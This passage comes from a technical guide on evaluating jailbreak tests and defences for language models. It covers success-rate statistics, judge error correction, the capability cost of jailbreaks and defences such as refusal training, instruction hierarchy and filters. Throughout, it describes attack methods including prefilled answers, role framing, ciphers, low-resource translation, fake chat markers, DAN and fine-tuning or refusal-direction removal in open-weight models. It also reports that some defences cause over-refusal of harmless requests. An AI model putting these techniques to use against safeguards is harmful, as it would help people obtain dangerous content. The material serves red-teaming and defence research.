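A tester also has to decide how many times to try each attack on each request, and what to count as one success. Adding a try number t to the earlier notation, let S(r, a, t) be 1 if attack a succeeds on request r at try t, and 0 otherwise. With n requests and k tries for each combination, there are four common success rates:

ASR(per attempt, a) = (1/nk) · Σᵣ Σₜ S(r, a, t)

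ASR(per request, a) = (1/n) · Σᵣ maxₜ S(r, a, t)

ASR(best) = maxₐ ASR(per request, a)

ASR(any) = (1/n) · Σᵣ maxₐ maxₜ S(r, a, t)

The per-attempt rate is the share of all attempts that succeeded, and the per-request rate is the share of requests on which at least one of k attempts succeeded. ASR(best) and ASR(any) extend the two rates from the prefill study to repeated attempts.

Suppose a developer has trained a model to refuse ten recipes, and a tester tries each of three attacks five times on every recipe (the numbers are invented).

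| Attack | Successes in five tries, recipes 1 to 10 | Per attempt | Per request |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 5, 4, 1, 0, 0, 0, 0, 0, 0, 0 | 20% | 30% |
| B | 1, 1, 1, 1, 1, 1, 0, 0, 0, 0 | 12% | 60% |
| C | 0, 0, 0, 0, 0, 0, 2, 1, 1, 0 | 8% | 30% |

The tester could accurately report that 13% of the 150 attempts succeeded, that the best attack worked on 60% of the recipes, or that 90% of the recipes were obtainable. Attack A is the most reliable on a single try, but attack B works on twice as many recipes. The tester can calculate all of these results from the individual values of S, so it makes sense to save those values as well as the percentages.

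Published comparisons sometimes mix these rates. Chouldechova and colleagues describe a study that reported success rates of 89% for its new attack and 31% for an established one. For each request, the study generated 392 answers with the new attack and chose the most promising, but generated only one final answer with the established attack. An attack with a 1% chance of success per answer would succeed at least once in 392 independent tries about 98% of the time.

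Repeating a request can work nearly as well as a sophisticated jailbreak. Chouldechova and colleagues sent Llama-2-7B the 160 prompts from the earlier comparison 50 times each, at a high temperature and without a jailbreak. At least one answer counted as a success for 83% of the prompts. The best of the 17 jailbreaks in that comparison had reached 88% on the same model with about as many tries, though with a different judge. A fair baseline for an attack with 50 tries is therefore the plain request sent 50 times. Timm and colleagues similarly sent each unmodified request ten times and counted it as a success if any answer complied.

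When Chouldechova and colleagues raised the temperature, the average chance that a single answer succeeded stayed near 20% except at the highest settings. But the share of requests with at least one success in 49 tries rose, because many requests went from almost no chance of success to a small one. A tester who sets the temperature to zero to make results repeatable would miss these rare successes.

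The number of tries allowed can reverse the ranking of two attacks. On the open-weight model Vicuna, Nguyen and colleagues found that an attack that repeatedly rewords the request succeeded 64% of the time, against 32% for the nested-fiction attack DeepInception. But the rewording attack could collect up to 25 answers per request, while DeepInception could collect only one. When the researchers allowed each attack at most five answers, the rewording attack's success rate fell to 16% and DeepInception's rose to 66%. They also cut the rewording attack from five searches to one, so the number of answers may not explain the whole reversal.

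### The judge

Nguyen and colleagues tested eight attacks on three small open-weight models, using 50 harmful requests and three automated judges. The simplest judge matched phrases, as in *ChatBug*, and another was a trained classifier. The third was a language model, Qwen3-30B, which used written criteria to assess whether the response refused and how specific and convincing it was.

One of the attacks translated requests into languages with little training text, such as Zulu and Scots Gaelic, and translated the answers back. It succeeded 96.0% of the time according to phrase matching, 62.7% according to the classifier and 2.7% according to Qwen3. It ranked first of the eight attacks by phrase matching and last by Qwen3, often because the model only translated the request back into English, which isn't a refusal but doesn't answer the request. On Vicuna, this happened in 31 of the 50 responses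 that the researchers read.

A tester can't correct for the choice of judge by assuming that one is always stricter. The classifier gave DeepInception a success rate of 0%, while Qwen3 gave it 37.3%.

In another experiment, the researchers sent Llama-2-7B the same 50 requests 100 times each, with no jailbreak and at a common default temperature. Phrase matching counted at least one response as a success for 100% of the requests, and Qwen3 did so for 50%. Some responses that passed the phrase test were incoherent text containing words from the request. An informal reading by hand put the figure at about 42%. Nguyen and colleagues did not validate Qwen3 as a judge, so the exact rate is uncertain. But Llama-2-7B had refused every request when asked once, and a few mistaken verdicts could not explain the difference between 0% and roughly half.

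Many tries also give a judge more chances to be wrong. If it mistakes 1% of harmless responses for harmful ones, independently each time, then after 50 tries it will wrongly count 1 − 0.99⁵⁰, or about 39.5%, of the requests that drew only harmless responses as successes. A judge that is accurate enough for single responses may therefore not be accurate enough for ASR(any).

Overall accuracy can hide how poorly a judging method identifies successful jailbreaks. *JailMeter* (Huang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) collected 330 responses to jailbreaks that contained no refusal phrase, labelled them by hand, and ran eight existing judging methods on them. One method found 98.6% of the real successes, but only 23.6% of the responses it flagged were successes. Another found 25.7% of the successes. A third found none but still had an accuracy of 77.9%, because most of the responses were failed jailbreaks.

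Huang and colleagues also had their own judge score 100 complete answers to harmless instructions, such as how to make a scrapbook, and it correctly classified all of them as full answers. Including this test in a first round takes little effort, and it can reveal whether a judge's scores depend on alarming words instead of whether the response does what the request asked.

Timm and colleagues had GPT-5.4-mini score each response from 0 to 1 on how far it complied, how relevant it was, and how much of a prepared list of harmful content it contained. A response counted as a success if it scored at least 0.75 on the first two and at least 0.5 on the third. If testers save the scores as well as the verdicts, a later tester can apply a different threshold to both rounds.

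They then compared the judge's verdicts with human labels on 600 responses. Five members of their red team labelled the responses, and two people independently labelled a fifth of the sample to check that they agreed. The judge agreed with the final labels 89.0% of the time. It wrongly flagged 2.3% of the failed attacks (8 of 354) and missed 23.6% of the successful ones (58 of 246), so it was much more likely to understate a success rate than to overstate it.

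Those figures make the judge look slightly better than it is. The judge and the labellers first disagreed on 84 responses, which the team relabelled without seeing the earlier verdicts. The new labels matched the judge's verdicts on 18 of them, raising agreement from 86% to 89%. The team did not recheck the responses where the judge and the labellers had agreed, so any mistakes they shared remain.

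### Correcting the success rate

Once a tester knows how often the judge makes each kind of mistake, it is possible to estimate the true success rate. If α is the true rate, FPR the false-positive rate and FNR the false-negative rate, the judge will on average report

q = (1 − FNR) · α + FPR · (1 − α)

Solving for α gives

α = (q − FPR) / (1 − FPR − FNR)

With the leaderboard's error rates, an observed 40% becomes (0.40 − 0.023) / (1 − 0.023 − 0.236), or about 51%.

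Rogan and Gladen published this correction in 1978 for estimating how common a condition is from an imperfect test. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (Lee, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) adds a confidence interval that accounts for both the number of tested responses and the number of human labels. If the 40% came from 100 responses, the paper's formula gives a 95% interval of about 38% to 65% for the true rate. Even with unlimited responses, the interval would be about 47% to 55%, because the 600 labels give only an estimate of the judge's error rates.

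The correction works badly with a weak judge. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) points out that the estimate becomes unstable when the denominator is small. If a judge flags 30% of failures as successes and misses half of the real successes, the denominator is 0.2, and a one-percentage-point error in the observed rate becomes a five-point error in the corrected rate.

Low success rates also make rounds harder to compare. In a random sample of 100 GPT-5.5 responses, the leaderboard's judge flagged two as successful jailbreaks, and both were false positives. With such a judge, a drop in the success rate from 2% to 0% may not mean the developer fixed anything.

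The judge's error rates also vary by domain. It missed 33.3% of successes in biology but only 11.4% in cybersecurity, and its false-positive rate was highest in chemistry, at 7.6%. Correcting for each domain's error rates changes an observed success rate of 40% to about 60% in biology, 45% in cybersecurity and 44% in chemistry. These figures are rough, since the biology sample contained only 60 successes and 20 failures.

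A judge's errors also vary by model. Chouldechova and colleagues describe two hypothetical models that both comply with half of all attacks. A judge that is right 80% of the time on each could still produce compliance rates of 46% for one and 60% for the other, because it makes different kinds of mistakes on their responses. They also cite a real case where judges often misclassified a particular safe response from Claude 2.1 as harmful. If a new version of a model refuses in a new style, a judge validated on the old version could show a change in compliance that never happened.

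The leaderboard's judge missed similar shares of the successful attacks on Grok 4.3 (23.0%) and Gemini 3.1 Pro (24.7%). Its miss rate for GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7 is unknown because the sample contained no successful attacks on either model. A correction for the most resistant models therefore has to use an error rate measured on less resistant ones.

The responses the tester labels also have to be representative of those in the test, as *Validating the Comparison, Not Just the Scorer* (2026) notes. Timm and colleagues chose 400 of their 600 so that responses the judge scored as successes and as failures were about equally common. In a test where the judge reports few successes, the ones it missed would be a larger share of all actual successes, so its false-negative rate could be well above 23.6%.

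The best safeguard is to label a new sample in every round and to run the same version of the judge on the saved responses from both rounds being compared. Lee and colleagues estimate that if a judge with a false-positive rate of 30% and a false-negative rate of 10% reports a rate of 30%, about 200 labels are needed to bring the interval below ten percentage points. A small pilot can show which kind of label is more valuable, so that labellers can focus on it.

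The correction applies to single responses. To correct ASR(any), a tester needs the judge's error rate on whole sets of tries, because one false positive makes the request count as a success. *Catching One in Five* (2026) similarly warns against combining an error rate measured for one unit, such as a type of failure, with a success rate measured for another.

### Small numbers and repeated attempts

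Even a perfect judge leaves uncertainty from the limited number of attempts. The Wilson interval, which Timm and colleagues use, gives a plausible range for the true rate after observing a share p in n attempts:

[p + z²/2n ± z · √(p(1 − p)/n + z²/4n²)] / (1 + z²/n)

With z = 1.96 for a 95% interval, an attack that succeeds 3 times in 100 has an interval of about 1.0% to 8.5%. A second round with 7 successes in 100 would fall inside that interval, so the increase could be due to chance even though the observed rate more than doubled.

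Repeated tries add up here as they did in the pancake example. With an independent 3% chance per try, the chance of at least one success in 20 tries is

1 − (1 − 0.03)²⁰ ≈ 46%

The result would be about 19% at the low end of the interval and 83% at the high end, so 100 attempts are too few to give a good estimate of what a patient attacker could achieve.

Zero successes do not mean a rate of zero. If an attack fails on all 179 requests in a benchmark the size of ClearHarm, the highest success rate that would still produce this result 5% of the time is

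1 − 0.05^(1/179) ≈ 1.7%

Dividing 3 by the number of attempts gives nearly the same answer. At a 1.7% success rate per try, an attacker with 20 independent tries would succeed at least once about 28% of the time.

This limit also holds only if the judge detects every success. If it misses 23.6% of successes, the limit rises from 1.7% to about 2.2%. If it catches only one in five, as the judge in *Catching One in Five* did with failures by customer-service agents, the limit is over 8%. That study concludes that a reported rate near zero from such a judge gives almost no information about the true rate.

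The formulas for repeated tries assume that every try has the same chance of success and that one result does not affect the next. The first assumption is often false because requests differ in difficulty. If an attack always works on 3 requests out of 100 and never on the others, its average success rate is 3%, but after 20 tries per request it will still have worked on only those 3. In such cases, applying the formula to the average rate overstates how many requests the attack will work on after repeated tries. A tester can check for this by trying each request several times and looking at how the successes are distributed across requests.

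Tries can also depend on each other. At a temperature of zero, a model gives nearly the same answer every time, so repeating the request adds almost no information. Several versions of one prefill are likely to succeed or fail together. An attacker who learns from each refusal may do better than the formula predicts. A provider that suspends accounts after suspicious requests may stop the attacker before the twentieth try.

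The 179 failures would also be weaker evidence than the formula implies if many of the requests asked for nearly the same thing. Nguyen and colleagues used only 50 of AdvBench's 520 requests to avoid duplicates and near-duplicates.

### Whether the answers are any use

A judge can confirm that a response is detailed and relevant without knowing whether it is correct. The people who labelled the leaderboard's responses were not experts in weapons or biology, and Timm and colleagues say they did not directly check accuracy. An attack that produces confident but incorrect instructions could therefore have the same ASR as one that produces working instructions.

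Nikolić, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *The Jailbreak Tax*, measured this with questions whose answers are easy to check. They used system messages or fine-tuning to make models refuse harmless mathematics and biology questions, then jailbroke the models and checked the answers. They also reworded mathematics questions to sound dangerous, to trigger a model's real refusal training. As a control, they reworded the same questions to be about unicorns and other harmless oddities, and kept only those the model still solved correctly.

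They define the jailbreak tax as the share of the original accuracy that is lost:

tax = (B − J) / B

B is the model's accuracy without the added refusals or a jailbreak. J is its accuracy after a jailbreak on the questions it did not refuse. If a model normally solves 90% of problems but solves 45% after a jailbreak, the tax is 50%.

Nikolić and colleagues tested eight attacks, mostly on Llama 3.1 models, and found that attacks with similar success rates could have very different taxes. Filling the prompt with examples of a model answering forbidden questions lowered accuracy only a little, but having another model rewrite the prompt could remove up to 92% of the original accuracy in mathematics. For these rewriting attacks, a high ASR would greatly exaggerate what an attacker gains.

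Newer models seem to lose much less accuracy when jailbroken. In *Jailbroken Frontier Models Retain Their Capabilities* (2026), Zhu, Wang and colleagues at Anthropic ran 28 jailbreaks on five Claude models with five sets of multiple-choice science questions. On average, Haiku 4.5 lost 33.1% of its accuracy, while Opus 4.6 at its maximum reasoning effort lost 7.7%.

Nineteen of the 28 jailbreaks used ciphers, and much of the difference came from the weaker models' trouble decoding them. Role play and other attacks without ciphers reduced answer quality only slightly on every model above Haiku. As a developer's models become more capable, the same stored attack may therefore produce better answers even if its success rate stays the same.

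The tax is low partly because Zhu and colleagues tried ten ways of prompting for the answer for each jailbreak and set of questions, and reported the best. They did this to model a determined attacker, and a casual one would lose more. Choosing from a list is also easier than writing a correct procedure. The loss was larger on questions that needed more reasoning. In a preliminary test on a longer agentic task, a version of Opus 4.6 without refusal training lost 40% on average.

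Zhu and colleagues recommend that developers not count on jailbreaks making a model less capable, and the results support this, at least for factual questions. On complex tasks, the loss of capability may be large. A tester can measure it by asking the model a few dozen harmless questions with known answers, with and without each stored attack. Repeating this in the next round would show whether a weakness with an unchanged attack success rate has become more dangerous.

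### What to keep from the developer

The tester has to tell the developer enough to fix a weakness, but the developer can train on anything it receives. Timm and colleagues shared an unredacted version of their report with AI companies before publishing a redacted one. If an attack from the unredacted version later fails, the company may have fixed the general weakness or only trained its model on that particular text.

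One solution is to write several variants for each mechanism and divide them at random before the first round. The developer gets one half, along with a description of the mechanism, and the tester keeps the other half for the re-test. Splitting the requests the same way lets the tester detect a model that has learned to refuse only the ones in the report. If the attacks the developer saw fail but the withheld ones still work, the fix was too narrow.

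The provider of a hosted model can see everything a tester sends, so the tester has to leave the secret half unused until the re-test. That half will have no first-round success rate of its own, but because the division was random, the disclosed half's rate is a reasonable estimate if each half is large enough. With an open-weight model, the tester can run both halves privately and have a baseline for each.

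## Closing a vulnerability by training the model

A developer that receives a report of a jailbreak can try to train the weakness out of the model. In their survey, Xu and colleagues found that fine-tuning is one of the most common defences, because the protection becomes part of the model's parameters and adds little overhead to each answer. But developers have to repeat the work for every model, so a fix in one version can be missing from the next. The survey doesn't cover attackers who fine-tune the model themselves, which anyone can do to an open-weight model.

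### Adding the attacks to the refusal data

The most direct fix is to train the model on each reported attack paired with a refusal. Anthropic seems to have done something like this for role play before releasing Claude v1.3, which refused popular role-play prompts but still answered requests encoded in Base64.

Jiang and colleagues measured how well this works against their template attacks. They built examples from both format mismatch and message overflow, fine-tuned Vicuna on 60% of them, and kept the other 40% for evaluation. They also tried two countermeasures that require fewer resources: a system message with a reminder to be responsible, and SafeDecoding, which changes how the model picks tokens to make unsafe answers less likely. The table gives attack success rates, measured with Llama Guard 2, and scores on MT-Bench, a ten-point test of conversation and instruction following.

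| Countermeasure | Markers removed | ChatML markers | Fixed prefill | Tailored prefill | MT-Bench |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 40.4% | 37.9% | 89.4% | 88.5% | 6.28 |
| Reminder in the system message | 16.3% | 2.7% | 63.3% | 86.2% | 6.07 |
| SafeDecoding | 55.0% | 3.3% | 90.0% | 83.7% | 5.93 |
| Training, 5 passes through the data | 2.6% | 33.3% | 23.1% | 30.8% | 6.15 |
| Training, 20 passes | 0.0% | 0.0% | 1.9% | 6.4% | 6.02 |

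Neither of the less resource-intensive countermeasures stopped the prefill attacks, and SafeDecoding made Vicuna more vulnerable to attacks that removed the markers. Training worked much better, but unevenly. After five passes, removing the markers almost never succeeded, but replacing them with ChatML markers succeeded nearly as often as it had at the start. Both are format mismatch attacks, so a tester who re-ran only the first would have wrongly reported that training had fixed the whole class.

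The measured success rate again depended on the judge. After five passes, the tailored prefill succeeded 5.1% of the time when judged by phrase matching and 30.8% when judged by Llama Guard 2. The rates may differ because the model added a refusal to answers that had already given some help, or because Llama Guard 2 made mistakes.

Twenty passes of training nearly eliminated all four attacks. But Jiang and colleagues tested the model on the same kinds of attack they had trained it on, so the result does not show whether it would also refuse attacks that used a third developer's markers or an opening in a different style.

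Every countermeasure lowered the MT-Bench score. Jiang and colleagues compare even a drop from 6.28 to 6.02 to falling from the level of Llama-2-70B-chat to below that of a model a tenth its size. Training a model to distrust a format is also likely to make it refuse some harmless requests with missing or unusual markers, which MT-Bench does not test.

### Training refusals that begin partway through an answer

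The researchers who measured shallow alignment in Llama-2 and Gemma also tried to correct it. Each of their training examples had a harmful request, a harmful answer and a refusal. They often put the refusal after the first k tokens of the harmful answer rather than at the start. If the request were for a pancake recipe, the response would tell the reader to mix flour and milk, then break off and refuse. Such examples are rare in ordinary training data, so the researchers constructed them.

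They trained the model to minimise

α · E[−log π(r | x, h₁…hₖ)] + (1 − α) · E[−log π(y′ | x′)]

where π gives the model's probabilities. The first term gets smaller as the model becomes more likely to refuse after a harmful opening. The second discourages changes to its earlier answers y′ to ordinary instructions x′. The researchers set α to 0.2, used k = 0 half the time, and otherwise picked k at random between 1 and 100. They fine-tuned Llama-2-7B-Chat with only 256 harmful examples, plus the ordinary instructions.

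| Attack | Success before | Success after |
|---|---|---|
| Prefill of 5 tokens | 42.1% | 2.8% |
| Prefill of 10 tokens | 51.5% | 2.9% |
| Prefill of 20 tokens | 56.1% | 3.4% |
| Prefill of 40 tokens | 57.0% | 4.5% |
| Optimised suffix | 36.5% | 18.4% |
| Changed sampling settings | 54.9% | 11.3% |

The training data contained no optimised suffixes or changes to the sampling settings, so the last two rows show that the benefit extended beyond prefills. This supports the idea that these attacks share a cause. Ordinary ability fell only slightly. On a set of everyday instructions, a judge preferred the model's answers to those of an older OpenAI model 49.5% of the time, down from 51.8%. Like MT-Bench, this comparison is weak evidence about whether the model refuses harmless requests that sound harmful.

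However, the longest prefill in the test was 40 tokens, well within the range of 1 to 100 used in training. *Any-Depth Alignment* tested much longer prefills on models with this kind of training and found that the benefit shrank steadily as the prefills got longer. After 500 tokens of a harmful answer, the models refused only about 40% of the time. A tester who knows how a developer trained a model should therefore include prefills longer than any in the training data.

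### Newer defences against prefills

*Fail-Closed Alignment for Large Language Models* (2026) mainly addresses jailbreaks in the user's message. "Fail-closed" is an engineering term for a system that stays in a safe state when one of its parts breaks. The paper also reports a prefill test on five models, using the first 5 to 25 tokens of an agreeing answer. Training lowered the prefills' average success rate from 49.6% to 21.7%, but on Llama3-8B they still succeeded 83.5% to 87.5% of the time. The paper concludes that some models may still need training aimed specifically at prefills.

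*Breaking Refusal in the First Half* (2026) reports that a model that complies after a prefill still represents the request as harmful, just as strongly as it does a request it refuses. When the internal state associated with refusal was restored, the model refused 74% of the time, while a random change of the same size had no effect. The correction worked only near the beginning of the response, and strengthening the model's representation of harm was less effective. Blocking the early response's attention to the prefill also raised the refusal rate by 21 percentage points.

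*J-Anchor* (2026) describes a slightly different pattern, where the signals for harm and refusal both weaken as the prefill gets longer. By the end of the prefill, the refusal signal has fallen to the level of a harmless request, but the harm signal is still detectable. The J-Anchor defence records both signals before the prefill begins and uses them to restore the refusal signal while the model processes the prefill and writes its answer. With this defence, fixed and deep prefills succeeded much less often on several model families. It would probably help less with requests whose wording already keeps the signals low, because there would be little to restore.

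J-Anchor requires no training. One of the defences in *Any-Depth Alignment* needs a trained classifier that reads the model's internal state, but it leaves the model unchanged. It refused nearly 100% of deep prefills and almost no harmless requests. A provider could add either defence to a hosted model without retraining it. But a defence for open-weight models has to be in the parameters, because these two work by changing how the software runs the model, and someone who downloads the weights can leave them out.

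The prefills in these evaluations were also fixed in advance. *Fail-Closed Alignment for Large Language Models* used stock openings from a benchmark, and *Any-Depth Alignment* used the beginnings of stored harmful answers. Resisting such prefills is useful, but it is weak evidence that a model would resist an attacker who knows the defence and writes openings to defeat it. For instance, Struppek and colleagues' prefills worked far more often on Qwen3-Next Thinking once they were adapted to that model.

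### Ranking instructions by who gave them

Role framing often works by presenting the user's text as if it came from someone with more authority. In *The Instruction Hierarchy*, Wallace, Xiao and colleagues (2024) tried to make models less susceptible to this by training them to prioritize system messages over user messages, and user messages over text from websites and other tools.

"The Instruction Hierarchy" describes two kinds of training data for GPT-3.5 Turbo. For instructions that agree, a request such as a 20-line poem in Spanish was split into parts, which were placed in messages of different rank. The model learned to answer as if it had received the whole request at once. For instructions that conflict, the model learned to answer as if it had never seen the lower-ranked instruction, or to refuse if that left no way to proceed, as when a user told the model to become DAN.

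Wallace and colleagues deliberately left jailbreaks for harmful content out of the training data, yet the model's robustness to them rose by more than 30%. The gain can't come only from ranking the system message above the user's, because the researchers put the jailbreaks in the system message. Perhaps the model learned to resist any text meant to switch off its rules.

This would also explain why the trained model was more likely than the baseline to refuse harmless requests placed inside known jailbreak prompts. It also did worse on harmless questions about its system message. Wallace and colleagues do not expect these regressions to be noticeable in typical use. For testers, however, they are a sign that part of the improvement may come from the model recognising what jailbreaks look like.

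Guo, Ceron Uribe and colleagues (2026), in *IH-Challenge*, repeated the approach at OpenAI with GPT-5-Mini and much stronger attacks. They define the hierarchy as a shrinking set of acceptable answers. Let Bᵢ₋₁ be the answers that satisfy all the higher-ranked instructions so far, and Cᵢ those that satisfy the next instruction. Then

Bᵢ = Bᵢ₋₁ ∩ Cᵢ if the two sets overlap, and Bᵢ = Bᵢ₋₁ otherwise

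If a developer requires JSON and a user asks for a pancake recipe, the model can satisfy both by writing the recipe in JSON. If the user then insists on plain text, the model can't follow both instructions, so it ignores the user's.

Each training task gave GPT-5-Mini a simple rule, such as never revealing a PIN, and a short program could check each answer. A second model without safety training acted as the attacker. It wrote a message meant to make GPT-5-Mini break the rule, tested it on the current version of GPT-5-Mini, and revised it a limited number of times. GPT-5-Mini then trained on the final message. The attacker's parameters never changed, but its attacks became harder to resist because it adapted them to GPT-5-Mini as GPT-5-Mini improved.

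This training probably generalised better than training on a fixed list of attacks would have. The model became more robust to attacks it had not trained on, including fake system messages. In a separate test, 127 paid red-teamers could refine their attacks and earned bounties for successes. They got the original model to break the rule in 36.2% of tasks and the trained model in 11.7%, despite making more attempts per task on the trained model (52 against 33). The success rate per attempt fell from 1.5% to 0.4%.

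Those percentages measure broken rules, not help with harmful requests. To test for harmful help, Guo and colleagues used difficult safety-related conversations with a set of safety rules in the system message. Unsafe behaviour fell from 6.6% to 0.7%. They then froze the trained model and used reinforcement learning to train an attacker against it. The attacker's success rate started low but gradually climbed, so a persistent attacker could succeed more often than the low rates in the other tests suggest.

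Scores on science and mathematics questions stayed about the same, but the model's answers became somewhat less appealing. It won 66% of comparisons with OpenAI's o1, down from 71%, and its score for user preferences fell from 0.46 to 0.40. To limit the loss of helpfulness, the researchers had included harmless requests that looked forbidden, such as asking for a password that was labeled non-confidential in the system message. When they left these out, the model scored higher for safety (0.974 instead of 0.957) but much lower for helpfulness (0.613 instead of 0.773).

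The instruction hierarchy does little to protect open-weight models, because anyone running the weights can write the system message, which the model has learned to give the highest priority. Even on a hosted model, the hierarchy depends on the model correctly identifying who wrote each passage, and Ye and colleagues found that models often infer this from style.

### Reasoning about the rules before answering

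*Reasoning Up the Instruction Ladder for Controllable Language Models* (2025) trains models to work out how instructions relate to each other before following them. OpenAI had already applied a similar idea to its safety rules. OpenAI's *Deliberative alignment* (2024) describes the procedure it used for its o-series reasoning models:

1. Train a reasoning model to be helpful, without any safety data.
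2. Give the model the relevant safety rules in a system message, and collect reasoning and answers that refer to them.
3. Remove the rules from the examples and fine-tune the model on what remains, so that it learns to recall and apply the rules itself.
4. Use reinforcement learning to improve the reasoning, with a separate model that knows the rules scoring the answers.

This could help with both of the failures Wei and colleagues described. In OpenAI's example, a user sends o1 a request in a simple letter-substitution cipher and tells it not to print the decoded text. In its reasoning, the model decodes the request, identifies the attempt to trick it, compares the request with the rules and refuses. A model that learned to recognise harm only in plain text can therefore convert an unfamiliar format into plain text before checking it for harm.

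OpenAI reports that o1 resisted jailbreaks better than GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro while refusing fewer harmless requests. The harmless requests came from XSTest, a set of questions with alarming wording. OpenAI's *o1 system card* (2024) gives the example of asking how to kill a Python process. These results suggest that a model can be made safer without refusing more harmless requests. But o1 differed from the other models in much more than its safety training, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of that training.

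*STAIR* (2025) tried to reproduce the method on several open reasoning models, most based on an eight-billion-parameter Llama, with less success. The trained models refused direct harmful requests more often but remained vulnerable to jailbreaks. They may have been too small to reason well about the rules, or the reproduction may have missed something in OpenAI's training. *STAIR* also proposes a competing method, which it found more resistant to jailbreaks.

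*Replicating TEMPEST at Scale* (Young, 2025) found a much larger benefit from reasoning in Moonshot's Kimi K2. TEMPEST is an automated attack that runs several conversations with the target at once, drops the unpromising ones and adapts its strategy in the rest. It succeeded on 97 of 100 harmful requests against the standard Kimi K2, and on 42 against Kimi K2 Thinking, which has the same architecture. The average number of turns before a success rose from 1.6 to 17.2.

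This attack is multi-turn and dynamic, so the result doesn't show how much reasoning helps against format-based jailbreaks. The comparison also covers only one pair of models. Young attributes the difference to reasoning, but Moonshot released Kimi K2 Thinking as a separate model with further training, which could also have made it more resistant. Young accessed the models through cloud services and could not rule out extra filters there. DeepSeek V3.1 both wrote the attacks and judged the answers, and its judgments matched a second judge's on only 78.8% of a sample, but judging errors alone are unlikely to explain a 55-point gap.

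Kimi K2 Thinking was the most resistant of the ten models Young tested, yet it was among the most vulnerable in Struppek and colleagues' prefill study. In that study, the attacker wrote the start of the model's reasoning, which might otherwise have caught the attack. An attacker can also bypass the reasoning by prefilling the final answer, as the results for GPT-OSS-120B showed. Reasoning about safety rules can protect a model only if the attacker can't control the reasoning or skip it.

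Visible reasoning can also create new weaknesses. Young cites an attack that exploits a model's displayed reasoning to lower refusal rates from 98% to below 2%. Ye and colleagues' imitation reasoning usually worked on o4-mini, a later model in OpenAI's o-series. If a developer adds a reasoning stage that stops ciphers but lets imitation reasoning through, the change replaces one vulnerability with another.

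*Reasoned Safety Alignment* (Cao, Xu et al.) trains a model to draft an answer in its reasoning, evaluate the draft, and only then reply. Checking a drafted answer may be easier than guessing what a disguised request will lead to. But anyone running an open-weight model could read an unsafe draft and ignore the refusal that follows.

### What someone with the weights can undo

All of these training fixes leave the protection in parameters that the user of an open-weight model can change. In the research on shallow alignment, fine-tuning Llama-2-7B-Chat on 100 harmful requests and answers raised its rate of harmful answers from 1.5% to 22.4% after two updates to the parameters, 76.4% after four and 87.9% after six. The fine-tuning changed the model's predictions most for the first few tokens of an answer, which refusal training had also affected most.

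Training the model to refuse partway through an answer made its refusals somewhat harder to undo, but deliberate fine-tuning on harmful examples could still undo them. The same researchers also designed a fine-tuning method that penalises large changes to the first five tokens of an answer. Fine-tuning on harmful examples raised Llama-2's rate of harmful answers to 88.9% without the penalty and to only 4.6% with it. A provider could require this method in a hosted fine-tuning service, but nobody can require it of a person fine-tuning a downloaded copy.

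An attacker can also suppress refusals without retraining the model, by removing the refusal direction described earlier from its internal states as it runs. How easy this is seems to vary. In *Breaking Refusal in the First Half*, no edit to a single direction, layer or attention head selectively removed refusal, and heavy edits mostly produced garbage. *Beyond Surface Alignment* (2025) proposes removing the refusal direction at random during training, so that the model has to learn to refuse without it. An attacker could still search the retrained model for a new direction.

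### Claims of lasting protection

Some researchers have tried to build safeguards that survive fine-tuning. *On Evaluating the Durability of Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs* (Qi, Wei and colleagues, 2025) re-examined two of them. The first, RepNoise, trains a model so that its internal states for harmful content resemble random noise. Its developers reported that the model still refused more than 90% of harmful questions after fine-tuning on up to 10,000 harmful examples. The second, TAR, aims to remove knowledge about weapons and keep it from returning. Its developers tested it against 28 attacks and reported that it withstood up to 5,000 steps of fine-tuning.

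Qi and colleagues first repeated the original tests with almost no changes. For RepNoise, they kept the same model, code and settings but shuffled the training examples differently for each of five runs. At two of the three learning rates, the worst run left the protected model about as harmful as the unprotected one. The original code had disabled shuffling, so repeated runs had always given the same result.

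For TAR, they ran three of the original attacks five times each and measured accuracy on multiple-choice questions about hazardous biology, where guessing gives 25%. The original paper had reported accuracy near that level after two of the attacks and about 45% after the third. In the new runs, the highest accuracy for each attack was over 60%, close to that of the model before TAR. The published numbers were within the range of the new ones, so the original paper had not misreported its results. Its tests had not included enough runs to find the failures.

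Replacing the original fine-tuning code with a widely used library, another small change, also made the attacks on both defences more reliable. A slight adjustment to the training schedule had the same effect for TAR. Qi and colleagues chose it after noticing that TAR seemed to work by making the first few steps of fine-tuning unstable. A more gradual start avoids that instability.

One of the changes involved only the prompt's format. An early version of TAR scored near 25% on the biology questions when the researchers left out the chat template and checked only which answer letter had the highest probability. When they added the normal Llama-3 template and read the full answers, accuracy rose above 45%, which showed that the model still had the knowledge and that they could extract it without fine-tuning. A later version of TAR fixed this weakness but became overly sensitive to harmless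 biology questions.

The defences also do not seem to have removed the harmful information, although their descriptions implied that they had. Fine-tuning RepNoise on 100 harmless examples largely restored its harmful answers. TAR regained much of its accuracy after training only on biology text whose content its developers had not meant to remove. Unrelated examples could not have restored the information if it had been gone.

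TAR's reported average also made it look stronger than it was. In the biology tests, 20 of the 28 attacks were variations of one fine-tuning method on one dataset. The original paper had also found that a common form of fine-tuning that needs little compute largely broke the defence. An attacker needs only one method that works, so the most successful attack is more informative than the average.

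RepNoise and TAR defend against changes to a model's weights, which are not format-based jailbreaks. But a tester checking a fix for prefills or role framing can make the same mistakes by running each attack once, using a single template or averaging over many weak variants. Qi and colleagues recommend that developers state exactly which attacks a safeguard should withstand. Their example is a safe's TL-15 rating, which certifies that the safe can resist an expert with a limited set of common burglary tools for 15 minutes.

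## Closing a vulnerability with filters and interface limits

A provider that hosts a model can block some jailbreaks without retraining the model, by restricting which parts of the prompt customers may write or by running guard classifiers that screen the conversation. The provider can change these controls without changing the model's name or version, so testers need to record the date of each test as well as the model.

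Each control blocks some format attacks and leaves others open.

| Control | What it blocks | What it leaves |
|---|---|---|
| Removing special tokens from user text | False turns built from reserved symbols | False turns in ordinary text, role framing, document formats, encodings |
| Keeping users out of the system message | Personas and false rules placed there | The same text in a user's message |
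| Rejecting prefilled answers | Forced openings | Anything in the user's message, including a request to begin with set words |
| Screening inputs | Any format in which the filter recognises the harmful request | Requests the filter can't interpret |
| Screening the reasoning stage | Harmful material the model writes before its final answer | Harmful answers that follow harmless-looking reasoning |
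| Screening outputs | Any attack that produces a recognisably harmful answer | Answers that look harmless on their own |

### Limits on what customers can write

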